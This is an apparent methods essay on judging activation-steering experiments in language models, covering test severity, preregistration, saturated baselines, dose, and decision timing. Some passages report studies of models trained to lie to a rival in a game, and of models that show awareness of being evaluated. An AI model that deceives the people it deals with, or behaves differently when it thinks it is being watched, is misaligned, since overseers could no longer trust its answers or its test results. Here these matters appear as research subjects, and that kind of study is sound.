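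Researchers can sometimes measure the probability that a prediction would pass if a rival explanation were true. If the rival is that any direction would work, the share of random directions that pass is a good estimate. In the invented example, a random direction would beat 95 of 100 others about 5 percent of the time, so that part of the test is severe against this rival. Only the prediction about true statements can test the rival that v lowers agreement with everything.

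A null result from the postponed ablation in Qwen 14B would be only weak evidence that ablation has no effect there. Aamir and Bin Adil expect no effect because the direction passed the threshold only narrowly. The standard error might be 1.8 points, as in Qwen 7B. In that case, the interval would include zero 95 percent of the time if ablation had no effect. If ablation cut flips by 27 percent, as in Qwen 7B, the rate would drop by roughly 4 points from a base of about 15 percent, and the interval would still include zero about 39 percent of the time. A null result would therefore be only about 2.4 times as likely if ablation had no effect as if it cut flips by 27 percent.

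Counting passes ignores these differences. A scorecard might have eight passes that each favour the mechanism by 1.5 to 1, and two failures that each favour the rival by 9 to 1. If the results are independent, the passes together favour the mechanism by 1.5⁸, or about 26 to 1, and the failures together favour the rival by 81 to 1. Overall, the evidence favours the rival by about 3 to 1, despite a pass rate of 80 percent.

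Correlated predictions also inflate the count. If two predictions are independent and each has a strength of 1.5, two passes favour the mechanism by 2.25 to 1. If the second always passes when the first does, for example because it measures the same effect one layer later, the combined strength stays at 1.5.

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, published an unusually complete record of their predictions, which shows both problems. They trained small language models on text in which they had weakened or restored the evidence for a grammar rule, such as using "she" after a girl's name. Of 42 registered predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored. One that passed was that the smallest dose of restored evidence would not bring the rule back, but no dose did, so this pass does not support their account of restoration. Two other passes largely count the same result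 twice, because they used the same three models and tested how often the models followed the rule and the margin between "she" and "he".

Judging a prediction requires knowing its pass mark as well as its result. Li and Sreedhar predicted that removing more evidence would weaken the rule more, and the four levels they compared came out in exactly the predicted order. Four levels can be ordered in 24 ways, so this order had a 1 in 24 chance of arising at random. But the registered pass mark was a rank correlation of −0.8 or lower, which three other orders also meet, so the prediction had a 4 in 24, or 1 in 6, chance of passing at random.

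Some researchers register how confident they are in each prediction. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) reports fourteen predictions with prior confidences. Seven held, four failed and three had split results. The confidences show which results surprised the researchers, but judging a test's severity requires the probability of each predicted result under both the proposed mechanism and its rival.

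### Showing that the prediction came first

Most of these studies record their predictions in Git, a version-control system that stores each change with a date and a hash. A hash is a short code computed from the contents, so it can show that a file has not been edited. The date is less reliable because it comes from the researcher's own computer, where it is easy to alter. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) used file creation times to confirm the order of predictions and scores, and these have the same weakness.

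Researchers can get an independent date for a prediction by uploading it to a public host before running the experiment. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) did this and cites GitHub's activity log as evidence of when each step happened. For *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), two timestamping authorities instead certified the hash of the frozen plan, which proves that the file existed by a given time without making its contents public.

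An outside registry, such as the Open Science Framework, stores the plan itself in a dated form that the researcher cannot edit. A public registry also makes selective reporting harder to hide, because others can find every prediction entered there. With private repositories, a researcher could commit five different predictions, one to each, and later publish only the one that came true.

None of these methods proves that the researcher had not already seen the data. The plan for *Luck Is Not Skill* described its test pool as never used for any decision, but the researchers disclose that they had seen results from the pool in three earlier checks. Software can't prevent this, but it can prevent some other departures from a plan. For *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the researchers built a tool that blocked an experiment unless the protocol exactly matched the committed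 version. After one part of the experiment repeatedly failed to run, they committed to a final attempt, and when that also failed, they recorded the result as missing.

### Sealed data, amendments and unscoreable results

Nobody can open a sealed test set until the analysis is fixed. Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, enforced this in code for two studies of networks trained on simulated fluid flow. The program loaded the test data only if the final evaluation script requested it and the registered plan was committed and unchanged. Modgil also committed the hash of every trained network beforehand, so nobody could swap in a better one, and opened each test set once. When a question later arose about one network's result, Modgil used exploration data instead of rerunning the network on the sealed data.

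Testing a prediction on new data alone may not be enough. Modgil predicted that a change in training would lower a correlation by at least 0.20. In newly trained networks it fell by only 0.15, so the prediction failed. In the networks that had suggested the prediction, the correlation fell by 0.26 on the same sealed data, so the prediction would have passed if only those networks had been tested. The equivalent precaution in steering is to recompute the vector from new examples as well as test it on new questions, because the original vector may have worked unusually well by chance.

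Amending a plan does no harm if the researcher dates the amendment, makes it before seeing the data it governs, and leaves earlier verdicts alone. After restored evidence failed to bring back the grammar rule, Li and Sreedhar considered whether much of that evidence had arrived too late in training. They registered and then ran a new experiment that supplied all the evidence early. This failed too, and they kept the original failures in the ledger.

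A registered criterion can also turn out to be badly designed. Aamir and Bin Adil scanned the attention heads of Qwen 7B, and the best head's AUROC of 0.840 beat the threshold of 0.821 that corrected for searching 784 heads. But the registered rule also required each head to beat a threshold based on its own shuffled labels, which was 0.924 for this head because its shuffled scores varied so much. Aamir and Bin Adil kept the registered failure as the main result and reported the more sensible test beside it, so readers can judge the rule for themselves.

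Some predictions should be scored as neither a pass nor a fail. Li and Sreedhar marked a prediction as unscoreable if the measuring instrument failed a registered check or if the intervention damaged unrelated abilities. At one dose, removing evidence for the "she" rule also damaged the models' choice between "a" and "an" in two of three training runs. The two predictions for that dose would otherwise have passed, but this damage made them unscoreable. In a steering study, the same rule would apply if sycophancy dropped but the model's grammar also collapsed.

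The check on the instrument is more questionable. A run's margin counted as valid only if it had risen to at least 0.5 at some point in training. No run reached that level at the largest dose of restored evidence, so the prediction about the margin could not be scored. But if restoring the evidence doesn't work, we would expect the margin never to rise. The matching prediction about behaviour did count as a failure, so the outcome is still in the ledger, but a check that depends on the predicted effect can turn failures into missing results. A steering study can avoid this by checking the instrument with something other than the predicted effect, such as a direction already known to move the margin at the same layer and token.

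## Whether a null result counts when the baseline leaves little room to move

A push can change a model's margin a great deal and still leave its answers almost as they were. This follows from how a margin becomes a probability. When a model samples one of two answers, the probability of the first is

p = σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

where m is the margin in favour of the first answer. The table shows how the rate of the first answer changes when steering shifts the margin by one logit in either direction.

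| Unsteered rate | Margin | Rate after adding one logit | Rate after subtracting one logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −3.9 | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| 20% | −1.4 | 40.5% | 8.4% |
| 50% | 0 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 98% | 3.9 | 99.3% | 94.7% |

The same push changes the rate by 23 points from a baseline of 50 percent, but by only 1 to 3 points from a baseline of 2 or 98 percent.

Such small changes take many more trials to detect. At a baseline of 50 percent, a researcher needs about 66 trials with steering and 66 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-logit push at the usual 5 percent significance level. At a baseline of 2 percent, the same chance requires about 510 of each for a rise and 1,340 of each for a fall. With only 66 of each, the chance of detecting the rise is about 17 percent, so a null result is only about 1.1 times as likely when steering does nothing as when it adds a full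 logit. At a baseline of 50 percent, that ratio is nearly 5.

If a rate didn't change because it was saturated, the logit margin should still have moved, by about as much as it does on items with more room. Steering the other way should change the rate more, since a 2 percent baseline can rise by 98 points but fall by only 2. A strong enough upward push should also raise the rate, because adding four logits to the margin takes 2 percent to 53 percent. If the margin didn't move at all, the null result counts against the claim however low the baseline was.

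The prediction about the margin assumes that steering adds the same amount to every item's margin. The amount may vary, because later layers respond nonlinearly and the model rescales its activations before computing logits. A researcher can check this by plotting each item's change in margin against its unsteered margin.

### When the average hides the saturation

An average baseline of 20 percent doesn't show whether any single item has room to move, even though it is well above zero. If the model gives the first answer to every item with a probability of 20 percent, a push of one logit toward that answer raises the rate to about 40 percent. But if a fifth of the items favor the first answer by six logits and the rest disfavor it by six, the unsteered rate is still about 20 percent, and the same push raises it only from 20.1 to 20.5 percent. Raising it to 60 percent would take a push of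 about six logits.

The scoring rule also matters, because many studies record whichever answer has the higher logit instead of sampling one. An item then changes only when steering moves its margin past zero, and a rate of 20 percent means that a fifth of the items have positive margins. If the other margins all lie between −1 and 0, steering that raises each margin by slightly more than one logit changes all of those items, but if they all lie below −2, the same steering changes none.

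An arithmetic experiment shows how the steering strength needed to change a model's answer depends on how far the logit difference starts from zero. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and examined its final-layer activations as it wrote one of the middle digits. They argue that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down, so an estimate near a whole number can easily give the wrong carry. They computed a direction from cases where the model correctly wrote 4 to cases where it correctly wrote 5, and measured how steering along it changed the difference between the logits for those two digits.

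| True digit | Unsteered answer | Dose at which the answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 4 | +0.3 |
| 5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | +0.5 |

The mistakes lay near the boundary between the two digits and changed at smaller doses than the correct answers did. A dose of +0.4 would correct the wrong 4s and leave the correct 4s unchanged, so its effect on the overall rate would depend on how many of each the test contained.

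This clearly illustrates the boundary account but is weaker evidence that the direction represents a carry. Wen and colleagues steered at the last layer, along a line between activations that produce 4 and activations that produce 5. Any direction that simply favours 5 over 4 would also change answers with small margins before others. The result also comes from one representative group of sums.

### Two null results for a truth direction

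Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, reports two null results, one of them from a baseline of zero. The task was a game in which a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained one version of Gemma-2-9B to do this by reinforcement learning, and it never told rivals the truth. A second version, which was instructed to deceive rivals but had no such training, told them the truth in about 20 percent of trials.

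A probe trained on both ally and rival trials could perfectly rank new rival trials by their true bit in both versions. Jayabahu added this probe's direction to the activations at four doses, with 1,000 rival trials per condition. The largest dose was about 8.6 percent of the median activation length.

In the reward-trained version, none of the 1,000 answers became truthful at any dose. If the true rate were q, the probability of no truthful answers would be (1 − q)^1000. That probability falls to 5 percent when q is 0.003, so the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is 0.3 percent. This bound applies to one condition at a time, and Jayabahu examined eight (four doses, each with two ways of choosing the sign). Dividing the 5 percent by eight gives a bound of about 0.5 percent that holds for all eight at once.

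These bounds on the rate are tight, but we can infer little from them about the margin, which is the difference in logits between the two possible answers. Jayabahu recorded the more likely of two letters as the model's answer. If every margin had been six logits in favour of lying, a push of five logits towards the truth would also have produced 0 truthful answers out of 1,000.

A second direction makes this null result more informative. Jayabahu also trained a probe only on ally trials, where the true bit always matches the answer the task calls for. When Jayabahu raised the doses to 1.35 times the median activation length, the direction from both kinds of trial made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, while the direction from ally trials did change answers. Steering could therefore raise the rate of truthful answers above its floor, and at these doses the direction from both kinds of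 trial had the weaker effect.

A floor can hide an effect until the dose is large enough. In a reward-trained version of Qwen2.5-14B, Jayabahu looked at trials where the true bit was 1. At 1.09 times the median activation length, the ally direction made every answer truthful and the other direction made none truthful. At twice that dose, the other direction made 57 percent truthful. A researcher who tested only the lower dose would have reported a null result for the other direction.

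### Whether item margins explain the second null

In the instructed version of Gemma, the rate of truthful answers stayed between 21.4 and 22.6 percent as the dose increased eightfold. The rate had room to rise or fall, so at first this looks like much stronger evidence against the steering direction.

The model told the truth in 21.1 percent of trials at baseline, but this average combines two different groups. It told the truth in none of the 496 trials where the true bit was 0 and in 41.9 percent of the 504 trials where it was 1. The second group started near the middle of the range, but in the first, about half of all trials, the measured rate could not fall and may have needed a large change before it rose.

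Saturation of the first group explains part of the flat response, but the low dose explains more. In a later sweep at layer 32, Jayabahu added and subtracted the direction at larger doses. At 0.34 times the median activation length, the rate of truthful answers on trials with a bit of 1 was 12.5 points higher when the direction was added than when it was subtracted. If the response is roughly linear in dose, the largest dose in the original test should raise the rate on those trials by about 1.6 points, or 0.8 points over all trials. The original results are compatible with a rise that small.

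Item margins can't explain why the two directions differed, because both acted on the same trials. At 0.69 times the median activation length, switching from subtraction to addition raised the number of truthful answers from 81 to 432 out of 504 with the ally direction, but only from 185 to 264 with the other. Steering at that layer could therefore change many of these answers, but the direction that was better for reading the truth was less effective at changing them. Jayabahu kept no record of individual trials, so nobody can check how many margins were close enough to zero for smaller doses to change the answers.

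The larger sweep also shows that there was some control despite the second null result. For the direction from both kinds of trial, the rate on trials with a bit of 1 rose from 36.5 percent at the strongest negative dose to 52.4 percent at +0.69, then fell to 43.1 percent at +1.37. Jayabahu had required the response to rise steadily with dose, so the full curve fails that criterion. The results support the claim of control only over a limited range of doses, and the effect could just as easily come from a preference for answering "1" as from a representation of the truth.

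### Floors and ceilings elsewhere

A direction can look as if it works only one way when unsteered scores are already near the bottom of the scale, because steering has little room to lower them. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or to an evaluator. Another language model rated each response from 0 to 3 for how clearly it showed awareness of being tested. Across the six models, at least 93.9 percent of unsteered responses scored 0.

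Heidari and colleagues then steered four of the models. Steering towards "evaluation" raised the average score by up to about 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Steering towards "deployment" did not consistently lower it, which they attribute to the baseline. The data support this explanation, since the four models' average unsteered scores, calculated from the reported shares, were only 0.04 to 0.06. Removing every sign of awareness could not have lowered the score by more than that.

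The missing decrease therefore shouldn't count as evidence that sign reversal works or that it fails. A better test would use prompts on which the unsteered model often mentions being tested. About 180 of Olmo3-32B's 3,000 unsteered responses scored above 0, and a researcher could start with the prompts that produced them. The researcher would have to generate new unsteered responses to those prompts for comparison, because some of the original mentions occurred by chance and would disappear in new responses even without steering.

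When the measure is accuracy, a high baseline leaves little room for improvement. In *Learning to Decide, Not to Reason*, Li and Chen (2026) trained a small add-on that computes a vector from the current activation and adds it at eight layers. The vector is not a probe direction, so their results are evidence about headroom rather than about what probes find. Over 13 combinations of model and task, the add-on helped more where the original model scored lower. On two multiple-choice tasks where Qwen3.5-4B already scored about 80 and 90 percent, all 24 add-ons they trained left accuracy within about a point of the baseline.

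Li and Chen reasoned that weaker models should gain on the same two tasks, and these models did. They report gains of 2.4 to 10.0 points in the text, although the averages in their main table imply 1.4 to 10.2. This is the right kind of follow-up because the gains might not have appeared.

Even so, headroom is probably not the whole explanation. A baseline of 80 percent leaves plenty of room for a push that favours correct answers. If every question had an 80 percent chance of being answered correctly, a push of one logit would raise that to 92 percent. The add-ons also changed many individual answers on the two tasks, with about as many becoming wrong as becoming right. The margins on those questions were therefore not saturated, but the push no longer favoured the correct answer. The add-on also amplified the answer's signal in the late layers by a factor of 6.4 in the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B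 but only 3.4 in Qwen3.5-4B, so the weaker model may have received a stronger push as well as having more room.

Part of the trend also comes from the way Li and Chen measured it. If a test happens to understate a model's baseline by 2 points, it overstates both the headroom and the gain by 2 points. Li and Chen treat the trend as a screening rule, not a law, and point out that the 13 results are not independent.

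In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) found a larger steering effect in a model with much less room to rise, the opposite of what a simple headroom rule would suggest. They had models play two-player games with two actions per player, and steered along a direction that tracks how strongly the payoffs favour an action. In games where one action is best whatever the opponent does, Qwen2.5-72B without steering gave that action an average probability of 0.65, and the instruction-tuned version gave it 0.97. The probability changed by 0.236 per unit of dose in the instruction-tuned version, compared with 0.060 in the original.

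For small pushes, the probability changes by p(1 − p) per logit. If every game were at its model's average, these slopes would correspond to about 8 logits per unit of dose for the instruction-tuned version and 0.26 for the original. The true difference is probably smaller, because the average of 0.97 may include some games with much more room, and downward pushes have plenty of room at that baseline. But the two models clearly differ in more than their headroom, and we would need the margins for individual games to tell by how much.

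### When the dose is too large

A null result can also occur with a mid-range baseline if the push is too strong. Once the push determines every answer, a larger one has no further effect, and any difference the push should have revealed may be gone. The remedy is a weaker push, which is the opposite of the remedy for a saturated baseline.

| | Baseline saturation | Saturation by dose |
|---|---|---|
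| Unsteered rate | Near 0 or 100 percent | Anywhere |
| Answers that change | Few | Often many, but the changes may cancel |
| Effect of a larger dose | The behaviour may start to change | No further change |
| Effect of a smaller dose | Still little or no change | The hidden effect may appear |

Ferraz and colleagues saw saturation by dose in an early sweep. Their prompts labelled the two actions J and P and assigned each letter to each action equally often, so that a preference for a letter would cancel out. At large doses, steering changed 78 to 99 percent of the models' decisions, compared with 10 to 30 percent for a random direction of the same length. In every large change, adding the vector produced J and subtracting it produced P, whichever action the letter stood for. Averaged over the letter assignments, the effect on the choice of action was close to zero.

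Such a push can hide a real effect. Suppose that without steering, the recommended action has a margin of 0.6 logits, or a probability of 65 percent. Adding the vector raises the margin by 0.5 logits because of what the action means, and also adds 8 logits in favour of whichever action is labelled J.

| Label of the recommended action | Unsteered margin | Margin with the vector added | Probability with the vector added |
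|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.6 | 9.1 | 99.99% |
| P | 0.6 | −6.9 | 0.1% |
| Average | 0.6 | 1.1 | 50% |

The average probability falls from 65 to 50 percent even though the vector favours the recommended action. Subtracting the vector also gives 50 percent, so comparing adding with subtracting shows no effect. The average margin, however, rises by exactly 0.5. Swapping the letters still cancels the preference for J, as long as the researcher averages the margins and not the probabilities.

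Margins may no longer simply add at large doses, so a smaller dose is safer. Ferraz and colleagues later used smaller doses and removed the component that favours a letter from the direction. The revised direction reliably shifted both Qwen models towards the recommended action in all nine of the tested games with a best action for each player. Because both the dose and the direction had changed, the improvement can't be attributed to the dose alone. They never repeated the large doses with the revised direction, and they treat the early sweep only as a warning about the method.

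Two directions can also look equally strong at saturating doses when one needs a smaller dose to reach full control. At layer 24 of the instructed Gemma, both of Jayabahu's directions completely controlled the answer at doses of 0.92 times the median activation length or more. When the true bit was 1, adding either direction made every answer truthful, and subtracting it left none truthful. The reverse happened when the true bit was 0, so the overall rate of truthful answers was about 50 percent whether the direction was added or subtracted. At half the 0.92 dose, the gap between adding and subtracting on trials with a true bit of 1 was 98 points for the ally direction and 43 for the other.

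### How to stop saturation from excusing every failure

Critics can object that these explanations protect a steering claim from any result. If a rate stays at 2 percent, it is at the floor, and if it stays at 98 percent, it is at the ceiling. If it stays at 20 percent, the individual items may be saturated, and if strong steering has no effect, the strength may have been too high.

As with redundancy, researchers can address this problem by stating a requirement in advance, here for how much room the items need. The invented registration in the previous section required the model to agree with between 20 and 80 percent of false statements before steering. A mixture of items with margins of +6 and −6 could meet that requirement even if no item had room to move. A better rule would require, for example, at least 150 items with unsteered margins between −1.4 and +1.4, which correspond to probabilities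 of 20 and 80 percent. The controls have to use the same items.

Measuring the logit margin between two answers also lets a null result count when the baseline rate is near 0 or 100 percent. Suppose a researcher predicts that steering will shift the margin by at least 0.5 logits, and the average shift on questions with a baseline of 2 percent is 0.05, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.15. The prediction fails, because the margin had room to move even though the rate had very little. If the shift is instead 0.8 and random directions produce much smaller shifts, the claim that steering has a larger effect than random directions passes, even though the rate barely changed. Free text has no single pair of answers to compare, but a researcher can measure how steering changes the log-odds of a fixed sentence, such as one in which the model says that it is being tested.

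Anyone who attributes a null result to saturation should also predict where the effect will appear, and accept the null result if it doesn't appear there. Jayabahu's results allow a rough version of this test. If the floor were the only reason that the direction from both kinds of trial did so little in the reward-trained models, a direction found in the same way should work where there is no floor. In another version of the game, the model had to compare two numbers to work out the secret bit. In that version, Qwen2.5-14B, when instructed to deceive rivals, told them the truth in 61 percent of trials where the bit was 1 and 15 percent where it was 0, so both rates had room to rise or fall.

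Increasing the dose of the ally direction, within the range where the model responded steadily, raised the first rate from 53 to 69 percent and lowered the second from 19 to 11 percent. The direction from both kinds of trial changed the rates by at most 4.1 points, with no consistent sign. Since the ally direction worked at the same layer and on the same trials, neither the baseline nor the task can fully explain why the other direction failed. Gemma showed a similar pattern, but it is unclear from Jayabahu's records which version of the model was steered, and even the ally direction had little effect there. The Qwen result is therefore the stronger evidence that the direction from both kinds of trial has little effect even when the answers have room to change.

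## Whether the intervention must act where the decision is made

Steering can also fail because it is applied at the wrong place or time. If a model's answer is determined while it processes the question, changing its activations at the end of its reasoning may do nothing, however much room the answer had to change. Some researchers instead infer where the decision occurs from where steering works best. Both arguments need a way to locate the decision that doesn't depend on the steering result.

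### Locating a decision

Suppose a model with 28 layers answers a yes-or-no question after 200 tokens of reasoning. It might make the decision at layer 18 of the last prompt token, before any reasoning, or at layer 23 of the token just before the answer.

A probe can find the earliest point at which a model's choice is readable, but the choice may still change after that. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five instruction-tuned models on four tasks with two possible answers each. They trained probes to predict the final answer from the last token before the model began reasoning. On three of the tasks, the AUROC was above 0.9 for 14 of the 15 model-task pairs. On the fourth, logical deduction, it was between 0.69 and 0.88.

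They then took 50 correct answers for each model and task and either replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or edited it to imply the opposite answer. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe AUROC | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by contrary reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
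| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |
| Social norms | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Sports | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |

On the anachronism task (for example, spotting an iPhone in a Second World War scene), the probe predicted the answer almost perfectly and the model hardly needed its reasoning. Contrary reasoning still changed 70 percent of the answers, so the answer was predictable early but could still change. On the sports task, where the model judges whether a sentence about a sport is plausible, the probe also did well, but removing the reasoning changed about half of the answers.

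Removing the reasoning can also mislead. If the answer stays the same, the model may have chosen it before reasoning, or it may have worked it out at the token where it had to answer. In Qwen 2.5 3B, removing the reasoning changed none of the 50 answers on logical deduction, although the probe's AUROC was only 0.690. A safer test of timing treats a choice as fixed at the earliest point after which contrary text no longer changes it. By that standard, Gemma's judgements about social norms come closest to being decided before the reasoning.

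### Crossing the task with the timing

The effect of a push before, at or after the decision depends on what the push changes.

| What the push changes | Before the decision | At the decision | After the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choice itself | Little effect, because the model has yet to compute the choice | Large effect | Little effect, because later steps already have the result |
| An input to the choice | Large effect, if the change lasts until the decision | Large effect | Little effect |
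| The output | Little effect, unless the change lasts until the answer | Depends on how close the answer is | Large effect |

A crossed design can distinguish these. The researcher picks a task on which the model decides before its reasoning and another on which it decides in the last sentence of the reasoning. An early push covers the last 20 tokens of the prompt, and a late push covers the last 20 tokens before the answer. The prediction concerns the interaction:

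interaction = (early push − late push, early-deciding task) − (early push − late push, late-deciding task)

where each term is a change in the margin. The next table assumes that a push adds 2 logits wherever it works.

| What the push changes | Early-deciding task, early push | Early-deciding task, late push | Late-deciding task, early push | Late-deciding task, late push | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
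| The choice itself | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| An input that lasts | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The output | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Both the choice and the output | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Late pushes may work better on every task because they are closer to the output, but that advantage cancels out of the interaction. In the last row, timing would seem not to matter if we looked only at the early-deciding task, but the interaction is still 4.

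A registered version of the prediction could require that the whole 95 percent interval for the interaction lie above 1 logit, and that the interaction be larger than those from at least 95 of 100 random directions. The prediction would fail if the whole interval lay below 1 logit. The researcher has to measure the interaction in margins, because different baselines alone can produce an interaction in rates. The cancellation also assumes that the push favours the output equally on both tasks, which the researcher can check by pushing at the answer token alone.

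Two tasks may differ in more than their timing, so a better test would use one task in two orders. In the first order, the model reads some facts, a question and a long irrelevant passage before it answers. In the second, the irrelevant passage comes before the question, so the model can't have chosen an answer when it reads that passage. The researcher would still have to check that in the first order the model does decide early.

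### Choices that probes can read before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues' tasks contrast early and late decisions, but their steering experiment doesn't vary when the direction is added. They took the direction from the last token before the reasoning and added it at every generated token, including those of the answer. This often flipped correct answers, and in every model and task it flipped them more often than random perpendicular directions of the same length did. The random directions also flipped many answers, and at high doses their flip rate generally levelled off around 50 percent, which the researchers attribute to guessing by a damaged model.

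The reasoning in the flipped responses gives some evidence about when the steering acted. In one example, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then accepted a sentence that fits only a basketball player. Steering that affected only the answer could not have produced that false premise, so it must have acted during the reasoning as well. In other responses, the premises were correct but the conclusion contradicted them, which steering the answer alone might produce. Another language model classified a sample of 200 responses, putting 47 in the first group, 40 in the second, and 108 in a third group that had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow.

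Cox and colleagues acknowledge that the push may have favoured the answer tokens directly, and suggest a follow-up that stops it before the answer. Another useful test would apply the push early while holding the original reasoning text fixed. If the push then had no effect, its original effect came through what the model wrote.

A second study, *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), looked at whether two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call an external tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Developers train reasoning models to reason at length before they answer. Just before the first reasoning token, probes predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. About 5 percent of the way into the reasoning, the AUROC dropped, but it was close to 1 again by the end. The early probe's verdict matched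 the verdict at the end of the reasoning in over 80 percent of cases, so up to a fifth of the decisions may have changed during the reasoning.

The researchers computed a difference-of-means vector at that early point, then added it while the model read the prompt and throughout its response. At the highest steering strengths, this flipped between 11 and 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction of the change. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task, with similar activation norms, flipped none. The size of the added vector alone therefore probably doesn't explain the flips, although the researchers tested only one unrelated vector.

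Qwen3-4B can answer with or without reasoning, which helps show when steering takes effect. On the When2Call benchmark, steering towards a tool call flipped 62 percent of decisions with reasoning and 29 percent without. Steering away from a tool call flipped 49 percent with reasoning and 18 percent without. If steering had only replaced a decision fixed before the reasoning began, reasoning should not have doubled its effect, so much of the effect probably arose during the reasoning. One reason may be that the total amount of steering was larger, since it acted on hundreds of additional tokens.

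Steering also changed the reasoning. When the steered model was asked to play a song but its only tool set the volume, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two other language models independently classified the responses and agreed on 58 of the flips towards a tool call in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. They classified 53 of these as relying on invented facts or user intentions. Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the models can encode a decision before they reason. The probes support this, but the steering results don't show that the early encoding controls the decision, because the steering continued after the reasoning began.

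In Cox and colleagues' study of the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, the probe's AUROC on anachronisms was above 0.9 before the reasoning, but steering along the probe's direction had a negligible effect. The researchers suggest that such a model relies more on what it writes than on its initial leaning.

### The layer where a probe works best

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared probes with steering at every layer of three models that handle text, audio and images. They steered the models towards joy, anger or sadness, and another model scored how strongly the generated text expressed that emotion. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 27, the probes did best at the last layer. Steering a single layer worked best at layer 18 for joy, 17 for anger and 20 for sadness, and had almost no effect from layer 25 on.

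The researchers had registered two alternative signs that probe accuracy and steering effect follow different patterns across layers. Either the two would peak at least five layers apart, or the correlation between them across layers would be below 0.30. All three models met the first criterion but not the second, with correlations from 0.36 to 0.55.

| Model | Best layer for probes | Best layer for steering | Gap | Chance that a random steering layer would pass |
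|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 27 | 20 | 7 | 23 of 28 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 25 | 15 | 10 | 23 of 32 |
| MiniCPM-o | 10 | 19 | 9 | 27 of 36 |

If the steering layers were chosen at random, all three models would pass about 44 percent of the time. The result is still useful evidence against the rule of steering where a probe is most accurate, because that rule predicts a small gap between the probe's best layer and the best layer for steering. But the gap exaggerates the difference in Qwen, where the probe had already reached 95 percent of its best accuracy by layer 20, where steering peaked. The steering peak in MiniCPM may also mean little, since steering four of its layers together had no clear effect.

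To test whether steering works best near the decision, Wang and colleagues converted each layer's activation into token scores and looked for the point where the emotion's name entered the top 50 candidates. The median was layer 23, which they treat as the point of commitment. They had registered three predictions:

- The model commits to the emotion word before probe accuracy levels off.
- Probe accuracy levels off before the model commits.
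- The steering peak is at most four layers from the point of commitment.

Probe accuracy levelled off at layer 20, so the second prediction passed. That prediction is the reverse of the first, so one of the two was bound to pass unless there was a tie. Only the third prediction concerns steering, and its result was exactly at the limit, since steering peaked at layer 19 and commitment occurred at layer 23.

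This was a weak test. Nine of the 28 layers are within four of layer 23, so a layer chosen at random would pass 32 percent of the time. Even if the hypothesis guaranteed a pass, the result would favour it over a random choice by only about 3 to 1. If steering in this model works best somewhere between layers 17 and 20 for reasons unrelated to commitment, two of those four layers would pass, and the result would favour the hypothesis over that explanation by at most 2 to 1.

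The verdict also depends on the choice of layer 19. In the full sweep, the average effect peaked at layer 18 with the smaller dose, a gap of 5 layers, which fails, and at layer 20 with the larger dose, a gap of 3, which passes. When the emotions are tested separately, only sadness passes. A stronger test would measure commitment in Phi-4 before looking at its steering peak again. If commitment also occurs about 85 percent of the way through Phi-4's layers, it would be near layer 26, 11 layers after the steering peak, and the prediction would fail.

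Steering had no effect in the last layers, which fits the idea that steering after the model commits comes too late. But no layers follow layer 27 to spread the effect to other tokens, so steering there might fail regardless of when the model commits. Billa successfully steered Gemma-2-2B at layer 22 of 26, which shows that late steering can work when the behaviour is a single word. Changing the tone of a whole passage may require steering earlier.

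### Steering before and after a question

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) asked models mid-conversation to rate a state such as their own happiness from 0 to 9, and steered them along probe directions for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. To test the effect of timing, they compared steering Llama 3.2 3B throughout the conversation with steering it only before the question, only during its previous response, or only from the question onward.

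Steering from the question onward produced 68 to 104 percent of the full effect. Steering before the question barely changed the rating for three of the four states. For the fourth, focus, it changed the rating by 0.81 points, or 29 percent of the full effect. Steering only the previous response had little effect for any state, even though it shifted the probe's score on that response by 9 to 16 standard deviations.

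The model has no rating to choose until the question arrives, so this is a late-deciding task. A null result from steering the previous response would therefore be weak evidence that the direction has no effect on ratings. The results match the prediction for steering that changes the choice itself, but steering that merely favours certain digits would give the same pattern, because steering from the question onward includes the token that produces the rating. Distinguishing the two requires the other half of the crossed design, a task on which the model decides early.

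With steering throughout the conversation, the directions for interest, focus and impulsivity each changed this model's ratings more than any of 20 random control directions did. But 7 of the 20 random directions had a larger effect than the wellbeing direction, so the timing result for that direction may not be specific to wellbeing.

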